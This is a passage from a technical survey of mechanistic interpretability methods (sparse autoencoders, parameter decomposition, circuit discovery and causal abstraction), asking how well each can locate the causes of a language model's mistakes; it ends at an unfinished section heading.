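Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents the word "snake" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the animal. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the snake feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the activation by itself at strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both options reconstruct the activation exactly, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the merged feature,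 which has the lower penalty. The "starts with S" feature then responds to other words beginning with S, but not to "snake".

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a case where the feature for a first letter failed to activate on a word that began with it, while another feature carried the information and affected the model's output. None of the public autoencoders they tested for Google's Gemma models identified first letters as well as a simple classifier trained on the same activations. Tuning the autoencoders reduced this absorption but did not remove it.

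If the model misspelled "snake", an analyst might see that the "starts with S" feature was inactive and wrongly conclude that the model had failed to detect the letter. The feature would be inactive because of a gap in the dictionary.

The amount of splitting that researchers report depends partly on their convention for counting it. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows Chanin and colleagues in counting a feature as split if adding another feature to a classifier that uses it raises the classifier's score by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

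### Thousands of small attention heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* extends the approach to attention. Its method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention, replaces a layer's heads with thousands of learned ones. At position $i$, a learned head computes a single number and writes it along a single direction $w_o$:

$$z_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v\cdot x_j), \qquad o_i = z_i\, w_o .$$

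By comparison, a head in GPT-2 Small reads and writes 64 directions. Only the $K$ learned heads with the largest $z_i$ contribute at each position, and training makes their sum match the original layer's output as closely as possible. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 learned heads replace the 12 original heads in each layer, and 64 are active per token.

The information each learned head moves is simpler than its attention pattern. Giving each head its own small query and key made the fit much worse, so in Pythia-160M each group of 64 heads shares a full-sized query and key. Each layer therefore has 96 separate attention patterns.

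In Llama-3.1-8B, the method found learned heads specialised for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three of them bring information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. If the third head failed, 34 and 35 would also fit, so an analyst might be able to trace certain wrong sums to one learned head.

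The researchers also measured how the learned heads in Pythia-160M relate to the original ones, which bears on whether attention heads are in superposition. They divided each learned head's output among the original heads, then counted how many original heads it took to account for 90 per cent of it. In the main text, they report that about 25 per cent of learned heads are spread over several original heads. But the breakdown in the appendix shows about half, with a quarter spread over two original heads and another quarter over three or more. The 25 per cent figure may refer to only one of those quarters.

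The 90 per cent threshold is also strict, since a learned head that takes 85 per cent of its output from one original head would count as spread over several. Other learned heads are more clearly spread out, such as an induction head for the word "you" that draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5.

In one set of tests, the replacement left 11 to 12 per cent of the variance in the attention output unexplained. Its errors correlated with those of an autoencoder trained on the same layer, both in the tokens they affected and in their direction. This suggests that the unexplained variance is more than random noise.

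Most of the learned heads were also inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random starting weights, which are not confined to the relatively few dimensions that attention outputs occupy. Starting the learned heads in those dimensions sharply reduced the number of inactive parameters and improved the fit.

### Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

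Earlier attribution graphs treated attention weights as fixed. They could show that a head moved information from one token to another, but not why it attended there. Kamath and colleagues filled this gap by writing the residual stream at both positions as a sum of autoencoder features. Let $f_a$ and $g_c$ be the feature strengths at positions $i$ and $j$. The attention score is then

$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top}W_K\, x_j = \sum_{a,c} f_a\, g_c\; d_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top}W_K\, d_c \;+\; \text{terms with a constant or a remainder}.$$

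Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features. The score multiplies values from the two positions, so whatever the features miss at each position compounds. Suppose a head compares a single quantity at the two positions, with values of 2 and 3, and the features capture 90 per cent of each. The true score is 6, but the pairs of features account for only 1.8 × 2.7 = 4.86, or 81 per cent of it.

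One test prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended with "Aunt", and Claude Haiku 3.5 completed it with "Sally". The attention heads responsible attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" in the input to those heads' keys, and the model predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

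The method is most useful for explaining mistakes when two answers draw on similar features. The model correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers depended on fairly generic features at the word "banana". They differed because of which heads carried the information, not because of differences in those features. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another when it didn't. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the query was enough to change "Yes" to "No". If the model got such a question wrong, the cause might lie entirely in the attention scores, which a graph with fixed attention could not explain.

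The decomposition explains attention scores, but a position's attention weight also depends on the scores at every other position. Shlegeris had pointed out this competition between tokens in one-layer models. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

### Dividing the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders use a second model with a different structure from the original. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. The goal is to find the parts that the network uses on each input, whether or not they correspond to heads or neurons.

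*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes early versions of learned decomposition. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, each part was a full set of weights for the whole network. The parts had to sum to the original weights, and the few with the highest attribution on a given input had to reproduce the network's output. The method needed a lot of memory because each part took as much to store as the network itself.

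*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the parts smaller. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where a piece reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. A separate network predicts the importance $g_c$ of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies every piece by a random number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and requires the output to stay close to the original. A piece with importance 1 is always fully present, whereas one with importance 0 can be present, absent or anything in between. A penalty keeps the importances low.

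Christensen and Smith applied this method to a toy transformer with an induction head. One piece was enough for each query and key matrix, but the second layer's value matrix needed 11. They attribute this to the task, which requires the model to copy any one of 128 tokens, too many to distinguish along a single direction. Because each piece must be rank one, a single function can appear as several pieces.

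They also decomposed GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP block made the right sport much less likely for one athlete, with little effect on the other. But they warn that when a decomposition covers so few examples, the unused pieces can take on new computations. The decomposed model can then give the right output using computations that the original does not use.

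Goodfire, an interpretability company, developed the 2026 version described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It adds a term for the weights that the pieces fail to capture:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

The sum is exact when $\Delta$ is included. Training keeps $\Delta$ small and treats it as unimportant on every input, so removing it should never matter. A further penalty discourages pieces that are important on many inputs, since they may have two unrelated functions.

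The main change is in how the method tests importance. Random values of $m_c$ rarely include the most damaging combination, so the new method also searches for the values that change the output most. This search could make some decompositions trained without it perform worse than random guessing.

This stricter test can expose mistakes that cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 2 to the logit of "love" and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removes unimportant pieces together could discard the pair. Goodfire's method may remove one and keep the other, so it has to treat both as important. The analyst then sees one piece's mistake and the other's correction, which a circuit chosen only for faithfulness could omit.

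The test can also be too strict. Suppose that 100 pieces have no role in the answer, and that half of them add 0.1 and half subtract 0.1, so they cancel. A search that keeps only the 50 that add creates an effect of 5. To limit this when evaluating a decomposition, the researchers make the search use the same pattern of removals for every text in a batch.

### A decomposed language model

The researchers decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. They found about 10,000 pieces in use across its 24 weight matrices. On average, 205 of these were important at any one token.

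| What they kept | Loss | Share of training compute at which the original model had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| The pieces, randomly weakened within the allowed range | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

A model that keeps only the important pieces predicts text no better than the original did after 12 per cent of its training, even though the increases in loss look small. The decomposition also failed under a longer search for damaging removals. The KL divergence from the original model's outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160. Removing several pieces that the method labels unimportant can therefore change the outputs a great deal.

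In layer 1 (counting from zero), one query piece and one key piece, both important on nearly every token, together made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention. The same query piece, together with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, also made heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that differed between heads.

A third combination links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" or "there", mainly in head 3 and less so in head 5. It often attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. An analyst working with pieces rather than heads can assign this error to a single combination instead of reporting it twice. The researchers did not establish whether the error makes the model's predictions worse.

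They also traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. One search found six pieces that by themselves gave "her" a probability of 0.895. But when the researchers chose the most damaging way to restore some of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that accounted for such combinations kept 150 pieces, and the probability under the same kind of test was 0.443.

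The six-piece circuit outperforms the full model because it omits pathways that favour other words, along with the pieces that suppress those pathways. It may be a good summary of how the model can reach "her", but it is poorly suited to finding the causes of mistakes. If the model had answered "his", the pieces responsible might have been among those omitted.

To test whether the pieces were useful for editing, the researchers chose one that responds to the opening characters of emoticons. They replaced the direction it writes with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. The edit needed no training, but LoRA, a conventional fine-tuning method, made the same change using 947 examples and affected other text less. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

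The edit described in Goodfire's *Paper Summary* supports the claim that the component detects emoticons. It is much weaker evidence of what the component originally contributed, because the researchers replaced its output. *Paper Summary* goes too far in presenting the edit as a demonstration that the method finds mechanisms the network actually uses, since edits to facts and to truthfulness have worked in places that did not produce the original behaviour.

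The pieces are also only partly reproducible. Between runs with different random starting points, the directions that the pieces write had an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for the features of transcoders with the usual training. A piece that an analyst blames for a mistake may therefore have no close counterpart in a second run.

The method did not use more pieces when it was allowed more, which is good evidence against splitting. Only 2.7 per cent of pieces had more than one match in a decomposition with eight times the capacity, compared with 57.0 per cent of transcoder features. This comparison is less convincing, because pieces that match poorly across decompositions will rarely have two matches.

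*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* lists other limits. The method has not yet been applied to a large model, and its attribution graphs estimate how strongly one piece influences another without giving the function that connects them. The researchers also have not settled how much robustness a decomposition needs.

### What each method counts as an error

These methods can disagree about whether the same decomposition is faulty, because they compare different things with the original network.

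| Method | What counts as an error |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A difference between the activation and its reconstruction |
| Transcoder or Low-Rank Sparse Attention, with the usual training | A difference between the block's output and the predicted output |
| Transcoder trained on the model's final output | A change in the model's predictions |
| Goodfire's parameter decomposition | Weights left in $\Delta$, or a change in predictions after weakening pieces marked as unimportant |

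If an autoencoder misses part of an activation that no later component uses, it has a reconstruction error but the model's performance doesn't drop. A much smaller omission can change the model's answer if later components are sensitive to it. Training on the final output instead of reconstruction error avoids this mismatch, but it allows transcoders to compensate for one another's errors. Testing many combinations of removals makes such compensation harder, but harmless interference may then be treated as a fault.

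All of these standards treat the original model as correct. If the model writes the wrong sign in a calculation, a perfect decomposition must reproduce that mistake. Low error by these standards therefore means that the mistake is somewhere in the named units, but the analyst still needs an outside standard to recognise it.

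## The same tasks analysed with different components

Two analysts may trace the same wrong answer to different places in a model if one divides the model into heads and MLP blocks and the other into neurons. To measure the effect of this choice, researchers have to keep the model, task and search method fixed and change only the component. Li and Subramani (2026) did this with five language models and six tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks stayed much the same across examples of a task but were hardly specific to that task. Circuits of single MLP neurons were far more specific but changed from example to example.

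### Estimating effects from gradients

Llama-3.2-3B, one of the five models, has 700 heads and MLP blocks and 229,376 MLP neurons. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each of them on every prompt, so Li and Subramani used estimates instead. Let $a_c(x)$ be the activation of component $c$ on the original input, $a_c(x')$ its activation on a corrupted input, and $L$ the log-probability of the right answer. The simplest estimate of the effect of patching is

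$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}.$$

The gradient is the rate at which $L$ changes with the activation, and the formula assumes this rate stays constant all the way to the corrupted value. Two forward runs and one backward run give a score for every component.

The assumption fails when an effect levels off. Suppose $L$ rises one-for-one with an activation up to 1 and is flat above that. Patching the activation from 3 down to 0 lowers $L$ by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. If the activation is 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 at those points, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the estimate is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2.

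RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward run, in which it replaces each non-linear function with a straight line from the origin to the function's current value. In the example, the line has a slope of one third, and the estimate of −1 is exact. But Li and Subramani computed RelP's gradients on the corrupted input, where the line would have a slope of 1 and the estimate would be 3 instead of 1. RelP also treats attention weights as fixed, so it misses any effect a component has by changing where later heads attend.

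### Reuse, necessity and specificity

The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani took the highest-scoring 10 per cent of components as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains every component that appears in at least half of the example circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

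$$\text{reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Necessity compares ablating the task's circuit with ablating a random set $R$ of other components, with the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Writing $\mathrm{acc}(X)$ for the model's accuracy after the ablation of $X$,

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}(R)-\mathrm{acc}(S)}{\mathrm{acc}(\varnothing)}.$$

The specificity gap measures how much more accuracy a task loses when the researchers ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's circuit. If $\Delta_{AB}$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they ablate the circuit for task $B$, the gap for $A$ is $\Delta_{AA}$ minus the average of $\Delta_{AB}$ over the other five tasks.

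Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of additions right. Its accuracy falls to 10 per cent without the addition circuit, to 70 per cent without a random set of components, and to 15 per cent, on average, without another task's circuit. Necessity is then (70 − 10)/90, or 0.67, but the specificity gap, which is the difference between the drops of 80 and 75 points, is only 5 points. The addition circuit is necessary for addition, but only slightly more so than other tasks' circuits are on average.

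The real results for heads and MLP blocks under EAP-IG looked much like this.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

These figures come from zero ablation, and the contrast between coarse and neuron circuits held when Li and Subramani used averages instead. They state that neuron circuits were more necessary than coarse ones, but on these averages that is true only under RelP. The coarse RelP circuits recurred reliably across examples, but removing them did little more damage than removing random sets, so high reuse alone does not show that a circuit matters.

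The low reuse of neurons depends partly on the size of the circuits. In Gemma-2-2B, a circuit containing 10 per cent of the neurons has about 24,000 for each example, many of which probably contribute very little. Reuse for addition was about 4 per cent at that size. At 1 per cent, each example's circuit had about 2,400 neurons, and 348 neurons appeared in at least half of the circuits. Reuse must therefore have been between 7 and 15 per cent, higher than before but still far below the figures for heads and MLP blocks.

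### Why the coarse circuits overlap

MLP blocks account for much of the overlap. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, and these blocks made up nearly all of the 24 components in a typical addition circuit found with EAP-IG. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22, whatever the tasks, so the size of the circuits almost guaranteed the overlap in this model.

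This can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama and Qwen models had many more heads to choose from. In these models, circuits for two tasks shared less than half of their combined components, but the average specificity gaps were still between −0.6 and 2.7 points. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. For most tasks, this damaged the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95 per cent of its accuracy while the others lost 25 per cent.

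Unlike the other neuron circuits, the one for indirect object identification could be ablated without changing the model's accuracy. A further experiment on Gemma-2-2B suggests why. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoder features and found 256 that recurred across the prompts about names. Ablating all 256 left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating the highest-scoring features of each separate prompt divided the probability of the right name by more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Another possible explanation for the neuron result is that the neuron circuits contain no attention heads, which are the main components that move the names in GPT-2 Small.

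On the other tasks, features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse in Gemma-2-2B was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, mostly because of addition. The specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of the original accuracy for features and 29.7 per cent for neurons. Feature circuits were smaller, averaging 226 units against 2,242 for neuron circuits. But during ablation the researchers left in place the part of the activations that the autoencoders did not reconstruct. At one layer this part held more than half of the variance, so a feature circuit may omit much of what the model uses.

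The two search methods often disagreed. For the same task, the coarse circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the search method therefore altered a coarse circuit more than changing the task did, so a report of "the addition circuit" means little unless it names the method. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present a software library, CircuitKIT, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. With every circuit, the library stores the search method and the choice between neurons and larger components. They also warn that a different way of ablating can reverse the ranking of search methods.

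Li and Subramani interpret the overlap more favourably. A model may develop general operations, such as retrieving the relevant item from a prompt, and use them in many tasks. The shared components would then be a real finding about the model rather than a failure of the search. In Llama-3.2-3B, three attention heads and 14 MLP blocks belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. One of the heads, L15H18, put 34 per cent of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47 per cent on the names in indirect object identification. This is consistent with a general retrieval head, although an attention pattern doesn't show what the head writes. The other two heads were less clear-cut, and one mostly attended to the start-of-text token. The researchers did not examine the functions of the MLP blocks.

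Earlier work drew stronger conclusions from overlap. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that the circuits for two related tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78 per cent of their attention heads, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Coarse circuits for addition and for science questions also overlap, which weakens that inference. A component may appear in both circuits only because the model can do very little without it.

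### Finding small circuits

Li and Subramani's neuron-level analysis builds on Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Previous comparisons had often used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, which have no special status, instead of the activations of its neurons. When Llama-3.1-8B had to choose between singular and plural verbs, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed almost all of it. Circuits of autoencoder features were no sparser than circuits of neurons.

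This is compatible with the low reuse that Li and Subramani measured. Arora and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over 300 pairs of sentences built from a template, which favours neurons that matter throughout the set. A few hundred such neurons can be essential to a task and still be a tiny share of the thousands selected for each example.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Across 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases. Rescaling one neuron can therefore cause this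 mistake, but if the model answered "Texas" without any intervention, the cause might be this neuron, one of the 234 that the researchers set aside, or an attention head.

An analyst can also let the search determine the size of the components. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, gave every block, head and neuron a mask between 0 and 1, which mixes its normal activation with its activation on a corrupted prompt. Training adjusts all the masks together and penalises the number of components that keep their normal activation. On indirect object identification, the resulting circuit in GPT-2 Small omitted half of the MLP blocks and about three quarters of the heads and MLP neurons, but still gave the right name a higher score than the other name on 95.8 per cent of prompts. Three earlier methods had kept every MLP block and almost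 every neuron. That comparison favours the new method, because two of the earlier methods remove only connections between whole heads and blocks, not neurons.

This circuit looks quite different from the one researchers had traced by hand. It has no heads in layers 8 and 11, so it leaves out L8H6 and L8H10, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the negative head L11H10. The training objective may explain why L11H10 is missing, because it rewards a large lead for the right name as well as agreement with the original model, and L11H10 reduces that lead. The circuit's predictions were also further from the model's than those of the best earlier method, with a KL divergence of 0.466 against 0.169. A search like this can find a small subnetwork that does the task, but it is poorly suited to finding unit-level mistakes because its objective favours removing them.

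Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies components but not which of them exchange information. That requires a different kind of unit.

### Nodes and edges

If heads and MLP blocks are the nodes of a graph, an edge carries one node's output to one later node. Path patching can measure the effect of a single edge by changing a head's output for only one later node. Because an edge has its own input, output and effect, an analyst can treat it as a component.

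Analysing edges can show which of a head's connections are harmful, whereas analysing nodes shows only the head's net effect. Suppose a head increases the right answer's lead by 2 through a later head and reduces it by 3 through an MLP block, and that these effects are additive. The head's contribution as a node is −1, so it looks faulty. Treating the two connections as separate edges would let an analyst cut the harmful one and keep the useful one. However, the search is much larger with edges, since Pythia-410m has about 400 heads and MLP blocks but 80,581 edges.

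In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different sets of edges mean different mechanisms. They used a copying task on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the same five words again, then has to repeat the target. The task stayed the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. Using three fresh samples for each of these five conditions in each model produced 75 circuits.

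The search method, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), tests edges one at a time. It replaces the activation an edge carries with the corresponding one from a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge if the model's predictions barely change. When two edges can do the same job, ACDC can remove the first because the second is still there, and then has to keep the second. A small change in the data can change which one it keeps. EAP-IG did not solve the problem. At the same circuit size, its circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the accuracy of the four larger models, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC.

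The circuits for rare and common words differed, but circuits within a band differed almost as much. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.37 on average, compared with 0.39 for two circuits from the same band. Makou and colleagues then took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. These extra edges raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81 to 97 per cent as much as in their own, whereas specialised edges would have helped mainly with words from their own band. Internal activations were also interchangeable. When the researchers patched an activation from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, the four larger models gave the first prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" because the circuits differ in structure but do the same job.

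How a researcher tests a circuit can hide such differences. An edge-level test lets only the chosen edges carry normal activations. A node-level test, which Makou and colleagues call source-level, also keeps every other outgoing edge of any component with at least one chosen edge. In the example of the head with two connections, a circuit that contains only the helpful edge contributes 2 under the first test and −1 under the second, because the second test restores the harmful connection that the circuit left out.

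In the Pythia models, the restored connections mostly helped. The edges common to all five conditions, a deliberately incomplete circuit, gave the largest model an accuracy of about 12 per cent in the edge-level test and about 97 per cent in the node-level test, an inflation of 85 points. A node-level test can therefore make an incomplete circuit look complete. ACDC's full circuits in the four larger models had little room for inflation because their average accuracies were already 88 to 96 per cent in the edge-level test.

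Makou and colleagues built a positive control to check that their method could detect specialisation, since finding none would otherwise mean little. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt selects one of two rules. Under one rule, the model must copy a token from the prompt, and under the other it must ignore the rest of the prompt and recall an answer from a memorised table. In six of the seven models that learned both rules, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not recall, and ablating MLP blocks damaged recall but not copying.

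In those six models, the circuits ACDC found for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches under the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other. ACDC can therefore detect two mechanisms that are this separate. It might miss a subtler division in an ordinary language model, where both mechanisms could use the same heads and differ only in the directions they use or the positions they attend to.

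Results were similar on a second task, subject–verb agreement. Edges found for one band kept 94 to 99 per cent of their benefit when applied to the others. Only Pythia-410m showed a statistically significant advantage on a circuit's own band, and the advantage was less than 2 percentage points.

### Tracing a mistake to a circuit

These studies mostly measure how well a circuit accounts for correct behaviour, so applying them to mistakes requires some inference. Suppose a model gets a sum wrong, and ablating one MLP block from its coarse addition circuit corrects the answer. The analyst can conclude that the block influenced this error and, given the high reuse, is likely to be active in other sums. The result does not show that the block contains a fault in how the model adds. The same block probably also belongs to the circuits for science questions and colours, so editing all of it could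 damage performance on those tasks. To claim that the fault is specific to addition, the analyst would have to show that the intervention affects sums much more than other tasks.

A neuron circuit supports a more specific claim about fewer prompts. An analyst who corrects the same sum by ablating neurons has more reason to expect that the model will still do other tasks, though less accurately. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating another task's neuron circuit reduced accuracy on addition and the three multiple-choice tasks by 26 to 31 per cent. The correction is also weak evidence about the next wrong sum, which may depend on mostly different neurons. To explain a whole class of errors, the analyst needs to find neurons that recur across many of them and show that ablating those neurons corrects new errors. Keeping only the recurring neurons is risky, however, because in the prompts about names the recurring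 features were the ones that had no effect on the answer.

Restricting a circuit to MLP neurons can also lead an analyst to locate an error in the wrong component. If an attention head attends to the wrong number and copies it to the end of the prompt, the neurons that take the copy as input will score highly, and ablating them may even correct the answer, although they processed that input correctly. The analyst can check for this by patching the outputs of earlier heads and seeing whether the same neurons then support the right answer.

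If an analyst extracts one circuit from prompts the model gets right and another from prompts it gets wrong, the edges that appear only in the second may not be the ones that cause the errors. In the Pythia models, about nine in ten of the edges specific to one condition appeared in only one of that condition's three searches. The analyst would need to repeat both searches on fresh prompts, keep the edges that recur, and test whether restoring the normal activations on those edges brings back the wrong answer.

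## Whether one correct division exists

Repeated searches in the Pythia models found different circuits that did the same copying job. Perhaps the search was unreliable, and a better one would always find the right circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate, so they could see how many explanations remain when a search misses nothing.

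### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual strategies on networks that computed Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An analyst can find a circuit and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and look for where the network carries it out. In one XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had an average of 535.8 interpretations that fitted it, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Starting from algorithms gave fewer explanations, but still produced 159 valid mappings onto the network.

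Researchers call this non-identifiability: the evidence does not single out one explanation. An invented network with two hidden neurons shows how it arises. For inputs $a$ and $b$, let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2,$$

and count an output above 0.5 as "true".

| Inputs that are true | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
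| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If any positive value of a neuron means "true", then $h_1$ computes OR and $h_2$ computes AND. The last step could be either "OR and not AND" or "exactly one of OR and AND". These two readings give different outputs only when AND is true and OR is false, which no input can produce, so ordinary data cannot distinguish them.

An intervention distinguishes the two readings. If the analyst takes $h_1$ from a run where neither input is true and $h_2$ from a run where both are, the output is 0 − 2 = −2, or "false". That fits "OR and not AND" and rules out the other reading. But the network never produces this pair of values on its own, so choosing between the readings depends on accepting evidence from unnatural activations.

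Some 2026 forum posts report a similar result in a toy network. The outputs of two leading subcircuits were too alike to show which was better, even on inputs well outside the training data. According to *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post in the series, counterfactual tests were more informative than observation or intervention alone, but the same problem appeared in the edges, the connections between components. The post suggests that the next step may be to study the weights instead of the activations.

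It is hard to know how much these results matter for language models. The count of 45,543 does not measure how much the explanations differ, and some of the differences may not matter to an analyst. A large model also uses the same weights for many tasks, which could rule out explanations that would work for a tiny network. But nobody can list every candidate explanation of a large model, so an analyst who finds one that works has little idea how many others would also work.

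### Stating where a variable is

Some of the ambiguity comes from loose claims about location. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise condition for when a variable in a simple algorithm is located in a set of units.

The analyst first sorts the network's units into cells that do not overlap, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a cell for units that the account ignores. For each cell, the analyst then supplies a rule that turns the units' values into a value of the variable. Together these rules give a translation $\tau$ from states of the network $L$ to states of the algorithm $H$, and a matching translation $\omega$ from interventions on one to interventions on the other. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

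$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that the translation covers, where "Solve" means running the system after the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

When a variable is spread over many neurons, the analyst can first use a reversible map to rewrite the activations in new coordinates. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation for this. Its score, interchange intervention accuracy, measures how closely a real network satisfies the condition.

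In the XOR network, we can assign OR to $h_1$ and AND to $h_2$, and the condition holds for every swap of activations between runs. It also holds if we group both neurons into one cell that counts the true inputs, with a last step that outputs "true" if the count is one. Both divisions are exactly right, so we could not choose between them by making the test stricter.

They can still lead to different diagnoses. Suppose training had left the last weight at −1.4 instead of −2. With both inputs true, the output would be 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, so the network would wrongly answer "true". An analyst who works with separate neurons could blame $h_1$ for outputting 2 when both inputs are true and only 1 when one is, or $h_2$ for subtracting too little. Either capping $h_1$ at 1 or strengthening $h_2$'s weight would correct the answer. An analyst who works with the count would find the count correct and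 place the fault in the last step.

An account that looks right can also fail the condition. Geiger and colleagues prove that an analyst can build any alignment by ignoring some variables, merging others into one, and merging values that the account treats as the same. Their example is a network that outputs the larger of two numbers. It computes how far each number exceeds the other (or zero if it doesn't), adds both results to the sum of the numbers, and halves the total. For 7 and 4, this gives (3 + 0 + 11)/2 = 7. They simplify the network to an algorithm that uses one yes-or-no variable, whether the first number is larger, to choose which number to output.

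The simplified algorithm is right on every ordinary input. But suppose an analyst runs the network on 7 and 4 and swaps in the two differences from a run on 2 and 9, which are 0 and 7. The network outputs (0 + 7 + 11)/2 = 9. In the algorithm, the same swap sets the yes-or-no variable to indicate that the second number is larger, so the output is 4. Geiger and colleagues present the simplified algorithm as an abstraction of the network, but it fails their condition here because the network uses the size of the difference, which the yes-or-no variable doesn't record.

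### Why the map needs a limit

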